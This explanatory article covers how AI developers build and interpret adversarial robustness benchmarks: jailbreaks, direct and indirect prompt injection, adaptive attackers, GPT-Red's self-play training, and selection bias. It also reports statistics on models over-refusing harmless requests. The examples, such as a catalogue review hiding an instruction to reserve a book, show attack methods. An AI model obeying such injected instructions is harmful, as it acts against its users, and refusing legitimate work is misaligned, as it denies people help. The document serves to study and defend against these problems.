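# Internal adversarial robustness benchmarks for language models and classifiers: design and limits

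## What an internal robustness benchmark is

An internal adversarial robustness benchmark is a private test that an AI developer builds to measure how well its own models and filters withstand people who try to make them fail. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The filters are classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Developers run these tests during training and before release, and publish some of the results in system cards (also called model cards), the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

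### Attacks and attackers

An adversarial input is designed to make a model get something wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that led a vision system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

With language models, the input is usually text, and most attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. For example, a public library might put a chat assistant on its website, using a model whose developer trained it to refuse to write pupils' homework essays. A pupil who gets an essay anyway, by asking for it as a speech in a school play, has jailbroken the model. The library has also instructed the assistant to talk only about the library. A visitor who types that this rule has lapsed and asks for the football results is attempting a direct prompt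 injection, which is an instruction that tries to override those of higher authority. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from material the assistant reads, not from the visitor. The assistant might look up a book in the library's catalogue and find a review that includes an instruction to recommend the reviewer's own novel.

*From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, which crosses the boundary between developer and user, from indirect prompt injection, which crosses the boundary between instructions and data. Usage isn't settled, though. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by victim: in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the user. The football fan example doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI counts that kind of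 attack as prompt injection, so one developer's prompt injection figure may not measure the same thing as another's.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it can control and what resources it has. In the library, the attacker might want a recommendation for a novel, know only what the assistant replies, control one review, and have twenty tries at rewriting it. In *GPT-Red*, the paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change a single tool response (one search result, say) or a few unprivileged files. It typically sees the user's latest message and may query the target a limited number of times. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a much more limited adversary, who submits one prompt and reads one response. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power, because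 they want to measure the strength of the defense rather than the limits of the attacker. The same model could get quite different scores under these three threat models, and all three scores could be correct.

Tests also differ in whether the attacks respond to the target. A static test fixes the attacks in advance. Somebody writes fifty reviews, and the library's assistant gets the same fifty however it responds. An adaptive attacker reads the assistant's reply to the first review and rewrites the review. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that such an attacker can learn where a defense works and where it fails. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection that work by making the user's real task more explicit to the model. Static attacks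 from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

### The worst input instead of the average one

Ordinary accuracy comes from sampling. The tester draws inputs like those that users send and counts how many the model handles properly. Robustness concerns the worst input that an attacker could find. Write ok(x) = 1 if the model behaves properly on input x, and 0 if it does not. Then:

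- accuracy is the average of ok(x) over inputs x drawn from ordinary use;
- robustness is the minimum of ok(x) over every input x that the threat model allows.

The minimum is a strict measure. A model that misbehaves on one phrasing in a million fails, despite being 99.9999% accurate, because someone who finds that phrasing can share it. In practice, testers use a softer definition. They take the minimum separately in each of many scenarios, within a fixed attacker budget (the number of attempts, queries, hours or dollars the attacker may use), and then average the results.

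A benchmark can't try every allowed input, so it takes the minimum over the attacks it includes. That minimum is either equal to or higher than the true minimum over all allowed inputs. So even with a perfect grader, a benchmark gives only an upper bound on robustness. A better attacker may lower the figure by an amount that can't be determined from the figure itself.

An error rate on a robustness benchmark also can't be converted into an error rate in ordinary use, or vice versa. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic." A model can score badly on hard attacks and still almost never misbehave in daily use.

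The worst-case view comes from work on image classifiers, where Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. Researchers then published one defense after another, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar progression for language models, from handwritten jailbreaks to automated search. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used language models to write test cases, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues used a model's gradients to compute attack text. Public benchmarks such as HarmBench followed in 2024. System cards now have a separate part on robustness. The one that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in June 2026 has sections on external red teaming (organized attempts by outsiders to find flaws), a live bug bounty, and adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing.

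### Who holds the test

Three questions sort robustness tests: who holds the items, who runs the test, and who sees the result.

| | Who holds the items | Who runs the test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark | The developer | The developer | The developer, which publishes what it chooses |
| Public benchmark | Everybody | Anybody | Anybody |
| Third-party private benchmark | An outside body | The outside body | Everybody sees the results; outsiders do not see the items |

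Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card lists results for "some of the internal safety evaluations" as a percentage rise or fall against an earlier model. Readers can tell whether the model did better or worse than the earlier one, but not what either model scored.

The private part of an internal benchmark may be an attacker, so "items" is too narrow a word for it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models. It sends an attack, observes the response, and tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its own automated system, which constantly attacks Gemini. Such an attacker doesn't need a fixed list of test cases, because it writes new ones at each run.

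That keeps it useful for longer than a file of old prompts, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to produce training material. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. The scenarios in that test were new to the model, but it had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the 0.05% partly measures how well it learned to deal with one opponent. A held-out attacker, whose attacks were not used for training, gives better evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attackers.

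Some developers keep tests private even from the colleagues who train the model, because those who can read a test may train for it, perhaps without meaning to. Google's guidance for developers describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team runs on strictly managed datasets. Only high-level insights go back into training. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a similar separation for the specialists who attack the model by hand.

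### One case from start to finish

Suppose the company that supplies the library's assistant wants to know whether strangers can steer it by writing catalogue reviews. The assistant can now reserve books as well as talk about them.

The company first defines the forbidden behavior as the assistant reserving a book that the borrower did not ask for. If the assistant reads a planted review and only praises the novel, the attack has failed under this definition, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable.

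The attack is a review with a hidden instruction to reserve the reviewer's novel. The company prepares 40 scenarios with different borrowers and questions, and allows an attacker five attempts at each.

The target is a specific version of the model with specific settings. The company can test the model alone (a model-level test) or with its production filters (a system-level test). The choice changes what the result means. If a filter strips instructions out of reviews before the model reads them, the company may learn very little about the model from a system-level test.

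A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Here a short program is enough, because it only has to check the reservations log for unrequested entries. If the forbidden behavior were "recommends the novel too warmly", the company would need a person or another language model to judge, and two judges would sometimes disagree.

The last part of the benchmark is the score. If 6 of the 200 attempts succeed, and they fall in 5 of the 40 scenarios, the attack success rate is 3% per attempt. The defender success rate over five attempts counts a scenario as a success only if the assistant resisted all five attempts, so it is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. The assistant looks much more robust when the same results are reported as a per-attempt rate.

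### What developers use it for

The most basic use is to compare training runs. Google's guidance describes "development evaluations" for this purpose, which teams run throughout training and fine-tuning to check a model against its launch criteria and see whether a fix had any effect. The absolute score hardly matters here, as long as both runs use the same test.

A second use is to catch regressions, which are old failures that come back in a new model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company turns human testers' findings into tests it can easily repeat. For the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts like the testers' own, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. OpenAI still broadly follows this approach, and it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks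 from earlier rounds of testing.

Scores also inform decisions about release, but they can't settle them alone, because a robustness score measures how often attacks succeed and doesn't measure how much damage a success does. A 3% success rate might be tolerable for unwanted library reservations but would be alarming for help with a biological weapon. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers analyze how severe the harm from a failure could be, who would be exposed, and whether anyone could control it once it had begun.

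Finally, a benchmark can support a public claim. OpenAI calls Astra "our most robust frontier model to date" based on its own static and multiturn tests. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" based on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Both claims compare the model only with the developer's own earlier models.

### Why the tests are private, and what that costs

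The most obvious reason to keep a benchmark secret is that people could misuse it, since a good set of attacks is a list of methods that work. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its use by bad actors. Leaking a model trained to generate attacks would be worse than leaking a list, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot access its capabilities.

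Leakage is another reason to keep a benchmark internal. Published test items can leak into training data, and a model may then pass because it has seen the questions. OpenAI raised this concern in September 2026 about ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability rather than robustness, on which Astra scored 100%. Citing possible contamination, the company built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Robustness tests have a similar problem, because a developer can train a model to resist the known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers commonly test defenses on fixed sets of prompts that, when they first appeared, worked on some earlier model.

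User data is another reason to keep a benchmark internal. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data", which makes the tests realistic. To the extent that they preserve what real people wrote, a developer could hardly post them online.

Nobody outside the developer can check the result of an internal benchmark. In the interviews behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for clearer reporting of AI tests, nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, which is whether somebody else can rerun the test. All the policy participants raised provenance, which is whether the score comes from the developer or an independent party. Internal benchmarks do badly on both. A high score may mean that the model is robust, or that the attacks were weak or the grader lenient, and a reader of the system card often can't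 tell which.

Outside evidence doesn't always settle the matter either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies described a UK AI Security Institute team's attacks on leading models and remarked that system cards, academic papers and social media posts conflict. Some of the conflict is only apparent. With one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow class of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A system card that reports the five-hour result and a post that mocks the ten-minute one can both be accurate.

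The external review of DeepMind's safety case suggests that when a developer cannot publish evidence, it should acknowledge that the evidence exists, describe its role in the safety argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Everyone else then has to trust the reviewers. That is probably easier than trusting the developer, but most outsiders still cannot run the test themselves.

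## Choosing the behaviours and collecting the attacks

### From a policy to a list of behaviors

A developer's usage policy is usually too general to test as it stands. Under the rule "The assistant must not do pupils' homework", the assistant should explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old and refuse to write the essay about it, but it is unclear whether it may write an outline with five headings. Someone has to decide this before anyone collects attacks, because otherwise two graders may score the same response differently without contradicting the policy.

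Designers can use existing law to decide which severe harms a benchmark should cover. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, covers three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. The researchers split these into ten subdomains and matched them to US statutes and international treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They used the laws only to choose subjects, and a bad response from a model isn't necessarily a crime. They left out offensive hacking, citing the difficulty of setting an objective threshold of risk and of separating harmful uses from legitimate ones. Hacking is also a serious risk, so its omission shows that a benchmark's list of behaviors partly reflects what its designers know how to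 grade.

What a model should refuse also depends on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Vetted security professionals get more help than the public. On tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a security flaw), GPT-6 Astra completes 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. OpenAI wants both results, so a test case has to specify the user and the setting as well as the request. Otherwise, a grader could mark correct behavior as a failure.

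Benchmark designers also set how many test cases each behavior gets, often without making a deliberate choice. The public part of FORTRESS has 87 prompts on terrorism and 9 on illegal weapons. In a plain average over prompts, terrorism counts almost ten times as much, and a single response can move the illegal weapons score by 11 points. For its cybersecurity safety scores, OpenAI averages each source of test cases separately and then averages the results, so that larger sources don't get more weight.

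### Where the attacks come from

Conversations with real users are the most realistic source of test cases, but they over-represent what ordinary people try and what the developer's monitoring detects. If someone extracts dangerous help without triggering an alarm, that conversation may never reach the benchmark. The worst requests are also rare. When OpenAI tested its monitor for biological and cyber misuse, it used borderline cases from production traffic and conversations from its investigations team, but it had to add synthetic examples of behaviors it had not observed in production.

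Staff and contracted red-teamers can deliberately search for those behaviours, often knowing far more than a real attacker would. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of Astra used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the company's internal safeguard policies. Four private firms also tested Astra through a special interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Some of these firms have worked with OpenAI over several launches, which the company values because the testers learn its policies and refine their methods. As a result, the collection is skewed toward attacks that need inside knowledge and toward the habits of a fairly small group of people.

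Bug bounties bring in more people, since they pay any eligible outsider who reports a flaw. Their rules heavily influence which attacks they collect. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without a redesign, will collect few narrow ones. Participants also have little reason to keep developing an attack once it qualifies for payment, so the first qualifying version goes into the collection, even if a little more work would have made it much more harmful.

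Competitions also collect attacks from many people, but the organizers set the scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, lists 19 public red-teaming contests that supply attacks for the company's tests. OpenAI ran Astra on 1,810 curated attacks from contests held in early 2026. Contestants trying to win have good reason to reuse a successful trick across scenarios. A large archive of winning attacks may therefore contain many copies of a few good ideas, aimed at the models the organizers chose.

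This problem is worse with attacker models such as GPT-Red, because one system writes every attack. OpenAI used a version of GPT-Red to test "dots", its always-on agents, which read a user's email and act on it. In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. That is reassuring about this attacker, but it is much weaker evidence than failed attempts by 16,600 different people would be. A model that learned to attack by trial and error tends to repeat whatever worked during training, and it may never try something that would occur to an amateur.

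### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It introduced them when recent models were scoring almost perfectly on an older set. The conversations are sorted by safety category, such as extremism. The model continues each conversation, and a grader checks whether its response and actions break OpenAI's safety policies. The main metric is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model breaks none of these policies. The model is tested without production filters. Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across these safety tests.

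Related sets cover situations that a single chat message would miss. In one, the model can take actions through connected services, and the grader checks both its actions and its text. Another contains conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is clear only from the whole conversation.

Failing 20% of such a set doesn't mean failing 20% of users. To get from one figure to the other, a developer would have to know how common each kind of conversation is:

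failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of conversation of (share of traffic × failure rate for that kind)

A hard set measures only the second factor, and only for the hard kinds. Suppose the library's assistant fails 20% of its hard set and handles everything else properly. Its benchmark score is 80% no matter how common hard conversations are. But if one conversation in 5,000 is that hard, it fails in one in 25,000, and if only one in 100,000 is that hard, it fails in one in 500,000. This share can also change without any change to the model. If a pupil posts a working trick in a group chat, hard conversations could become a hundred times as common by the evening.

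Estimating how often a model fails in use requires a representative sample of conversations instead of the hard set. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted this approach with de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It had the new model write a fresh final response to each conversation, then labeled the responses automatically. This gives an approximate failure rate, but the users were talking to the old model and might have pushed differently against the new one. A representative sample can also miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Developers therefore need the hard set to test for rare failures and the representative sample to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the more common ones.

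### A set of attacks on older models

The static jailbreak set in the GPT-6 Astra system card is a fixed collection of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, assembled by OpenAI without user conversations. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category come from a held-out attacker. The test again runs without production filters. The figures below show the percentage of attacks each model withstood, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the family.

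| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5 (8.3–14.9) | 12.1 (8.8–15.5) | 22.3 (18.1–26.5) | 38.0 (33.1–43.0) | 57.0 (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |
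| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is large, at more than 90 points in the high-risk biology category. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance, and their widths suggest roughly 400 prompts per category. But they only describe how much the score might vary with another batch of similar prompts. They don't account for a different kind of attacker, or for the attackers having targeted older models.

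OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores are to be expected for that reason. The choice of prompts can change a model's score so much that one figure alone can be badly misleading. In another OpenAI test, a biology evaluation that draws on synthetic data, red-teaming and production data, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe requests. It resisted 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in the jailbreak set.

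The table gives a single figure for both halves of the set, so it doesn't show directly how Astra did against the held-out attacker. But even if all of Astra's failures came from the held-out half, its failure rate there would be only twice the overall rate, or 5.4% for high-risk biology and 17% for cybersecurity. Astra therefore withstood at least 83% of the held-out attacker's cybersecurity prompts, well above the older models' overall scores, so it can't simply have memorized the attacks it trained on.

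### How selection makes an old model look bad

A benchmark built from prompts that broke an earlier model can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, each with a 10% chance of breaking model A on any given run. The outcome varies because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. The tester runs each prompt once, and keeps only the 100 or so that succeed as a benchmark.

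Model A scores 0% on the benchmark because the tester kept only the prompts that broke it. The tester then runs model B, an exact copy of A. Each of the 100 prompts still has a 10% chance of working, so about 10 succeed and B appears to be 90% robust. The tester could report a 90-point improvement, but A would also score about 90% if it were rerun.

This is regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result will usually be closer to the average. The size of the effect depends on how much luck there was. Let p be a prompt's chance of breaking A, with mean μ and variance σ² across the 1,000 prompts. A prompt gets into the benchmark with probability p and then succeeds again with probability p, so the expected failure rate on a rerun is

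E[p²] / E[p] = μ + σ²/μ

The average prompt breaks A 10% of the time in each of these cases, but the reruns come out very differently:

- If all 1,000 prompts work 10% of the time, the variance is zero. A scores about 90% on the rerun.
- If 100 prompts work 55% of the time and 900 work 5% of the time, the benchmark will contain about 55 of the first kind and 45 of the second. A scores about 67.5% on the rerun.
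- If 100 prompts always work and 900 never do, the benchmark contains only the reliable ones. A scores 0% again, and so does its copy.

Rerunning the old model removes this error and requires very few resources. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them, which implies that it reruns them. So luck probably explains little of GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% on high-risk biology. Most of those prompts seem to break it reliably.

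Rerunning doesn't remove the other kind of selection bias, though. Prompts chosen to break one model concentrate on that model's weaknesses, which other models may not share. Suppose A and B each fail every time on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, but only 20 of those prompts are the same. The two models are equally robust. If the tester collects the 100 prompts that break A, then A scores 0% and B scores 80% on every rerun. The scores would be reversed if the tester collected the prompts that break B instead.

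For FORTRESS, expert red-teamers probed several leading models and then wrote prompts. Knight and colleagues warn that choosing prompts adversarially generally makes comparisons unfair, because the prompts may be harder on models that resemble the original targets. They therefore divided the work about equally between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with the last fifth going to models from other developers. This makes the comparison fairer among those four companies, but a model from another company may still get an easier test.

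Some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra must be due to this kind of selection, though the table doesn't show how much. Selection probably doesn't explain all of it, because OpenAI also reports an improvement against adaptive attackers, which don't rely on prompts that worked on an older model. Comparisons within the GPT-6 family are more reliable because the attackers were told to break earlier models. Astra's 11.5-point lead over GPT-6 Sol on high-risk biology is therefore more informative than its 91.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

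The Production Benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias, since OpenAI built them around its existing models' mistakes. A new model can gain a few points just by making different mistakes. A developer can check for this by setting aside a random sample of conversations before picking out the failures, then running the old and new models on that sample as well. If the new model is better on the hard set but not on the random sample, the gain may come from this bias, although the random sample may contain too few hard cases to settle the question.

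### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect robustness score. This matters most when a developer has just made a model stricter, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that OpenAI saw its new models become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. GPT-6 Astra's static scores therefore did not guarantee similar results for its successor.

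The biosecurity organization SecureBio ran into a similar problem when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without its biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening, unlike earlier models in the same condition. (With full production safeguards, the model refused the task throughout.) SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. But a test made up only of harmful requests can't show whether the new variant would also refuse an ordinary question from a hospital laboratory.

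The usual remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless request on the same subject. FORTRESS does this for all 500 of its published attacks. One attack concerns a famous robbery in Boston in 1950, and its harmless partner just asks for an account of what happened. The red-teamer who wrote the attack also wrote the partner. Each model then gets two scores from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both. The risk score measures how much potentially harmful help it gave in response to the attacks, and the over-refusal score measures how often it refused the harmless requests. Knight and colleagues tested 26 models in 2025, including these:

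| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best risk score of the four models, but it also refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. OpenAI's o1 was 7.6 points worse on risk and 16.6 points better on over-refusal, and many developers would prefer that balance. o1 is probably the right choice for a chatbot that helps with cooking. If the subject is nerve agents, a developer might accept a model that refuses many harmless questions from chemistry students. Developers can't make this choice from the two scores alone, and averaging them into one number would hide the tradeoff.

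Recent models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In OpenAI's biology evaluation, safe responses to severe requests rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, and reached 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. In SecureBio's BioTIER test of Astra with its safeguards on, refusals rose from 66.2% to 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought the system should refuse, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI found no such trade-off in its broader safety evaluations, where Astra both handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer legitimate ones. The effect of robustness on wrongful refusals seems to depend on the subject, so a developer should pair harmful and harmless requests within each category instead of relying on one general test of helpfulness.

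Luna withstood 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks in the static jailbreak set, against 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol, the more capable model. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate, so its results on this set are harder to interpret.

Harmless requests are only useful if they are close enough to the attacks. Almost any model will give an account of a robbery in 1950, so a low over-refusal score on requests like that isn't strong evidence of good judgment. It helps to copy the form of the attack as well as its subject. The pupil in the library got an essay by asking for it as a speech in a school play. A developer that trains against this trick may end up with a model that refuses harmless requests involving school plays. To check for this, it could add a request from a drama teacher for a real speech,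 with the same setting and much of the same wording as the pupil's request.

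## Attackers that adapt during the test

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their models against adaptive attackers as well as static test sets. The score then depends on the model and on how capable the attacker is, what it can see, and how long it may keep trying.

### The loop

Whether the attacker is a person or a program, the test repeats a few steps:

1. The attacker writes an attack with a set goal, such as getting the library's assistant to reserve an unwanted novel.
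2. The tester places the attack where the threat model allows and runs the target.
3. The attacker receives feedback, which may be only the target's reply or may include a score.
4. The attacker revises the attack or tries a new idea.
5. The test stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The amount of feedback an attacker gets in step 3 varies a great deal. Someone who plants a review in the library's catalogue sees only the assistant's reply. Wallace and colleagues often give GPT-Red much more, including the probabilities the target assigned to the words it wrote, and sometimes a record of everything the target did after reading the attack. An attacker can use the probabilities to learn even from failed attempts. If a new draft makes the assistant more likely to start a reservation, raising the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attacker has a reason to keep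 working on it.

An attacker could also make separate attempts without learning from any of them, a method called best-of-N. Wallace and colleagues compared this with the loop, using the same model as attacker and the same number of queries. The attacker that could build on earlier attempts succeeded in more cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries. In a made-up example where every attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 26% of the time. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise its next attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, the figure is 93%.

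### What adaptation adds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect with a single harness, the program that passes text between attacker and target and tracks the state of the test. They wrote 21 scenarios. In one, the target drafts replies to support tickets. In another, it decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to reviewers. A program checks the output for a specific violation, such as accepting a paper whose scores were too low.

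Each of three models served as both attacker and target. Each pairing had five contests per scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and had access to all the earlier ones, while the target started each round with no record of earlier ones. The table shows how often attackers beat each target within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
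|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have rated all three models as almost perfect. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, a limit that the researchers chose to save computing power, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues posted for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

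Some of this rise would happen without adaptation, because 15 attempts are more likely to succeed than one. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with attackers that could see their earlier attempts and attackers that could not, allowing each 15 attempts. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Part of the benefit may simply be that memory helps attackers avoid repeating earlier attempts. Memory helped Opus, which won 11 of its 18 contests with it, much more than GPT-5.4, which won 2 of 18.

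Results also depend on whether the target remembers earlier rounds. In another experiment, Opus attacked three targets and won 31 of 54 contests when the target forgot each round, but 17 of 54 when the target remembered the conversation. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions for a single continuous conversation, Opus won 8. Testing a target that keeps no memory between rounds is realistic if an attacker can open a new chat at any time, but it would exaggerate the danger for a product that recognizes returning users.

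Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them without letting the attacker respond. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A static set built from an adaptive attacker's successes is therefore a much weaker test of a new model than the attacker itself. Success rates also varied widely between models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

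### People, prompted models, search and trained attackers

Developers can fill the attacker's role in several ways, which differ in cost, strength and variety.

| Attacker | Main cost | Strength | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hours of skilled work | Very uneven | High in a large group; people can invent new kinds of attack |
| A prompted language model | Model queries | Depends on the model and its harness | Limited by the model's habits and refusals |
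| A search method | Many queries, and sometimes access to the target's internals | Often high against the model it searched, lower against others | Limited by the search procedure |
| A model trained to attack | A large training run, then model queries | The highest in OpenAI's comparison | Can shrink to a few tricks during training |

OpenAI finds that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and produce too few attacks to train a model on. Prompted models are much faster. The 945 contests in *Adaptive Adversaries* averaged less than seven minutes each, so a developer could repeat the whole set whenever its model changed.

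The choice of attacker can change the result as much as the choice of target. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as an attacker, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model's own refusals limit what it can find, so a low count may reflect refusals as well as a lack of skill. The harness also affects the result. In a competition they organized, every team used the same small open model, yet the teams' attack success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points.

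Opus was the strongest attacker overall, but in the support-ticket scenario it won 9 contests, while Gemini won all 15 of its own. This is a good reason to use several attackers. The paper's headline figure is that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. That is weaker evidence, because the three had three times as many contests in total, and two inputs counted as distinct unless they matched exactly. Models rarely write the same text twice, so one attacker with three times as many contests might have found just as many distinct inputs.

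A search method generates many variants of an attack, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Some methods use the target's gradients to choose small changes to the text, since gradients indicate how each change would affect the output. These methods often need many queries and access to the target's internals, and the attacks they find may not work on other models. Other methods have a language model propose the variants, so the categories of prompted model and search method overlap. TAP, for example, grows a tree of candidate attacks and prunes the weak branches.

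Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attack techniques that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Using a suite makes the results less dependent on any one method. OpenAI has focused more on a single trained attacker, GPT-Red. Anthropic tests adaptive attackers separately in coding, computer use and browsing, where an attacker may control different things, such as a file in a code repository or the text of a web page.

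### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on this stage of training for one of its recent GPT-5 models. The method is called self-play because the attacker and a group of defending models train against each other. One round goes like this:

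1. The training program picks a task, a defender, and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak (simulated) private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them out on the defender. These drafts don't count toward its reward.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules of the threat model.
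4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. Both models receive their rewards, and the program updates them.

For indirect prompt injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the attack and finish the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could succeed by abandoning its work whenever an email looked odd. Both sides can lose a round if the attack fails but the defender doesn't finish the task.

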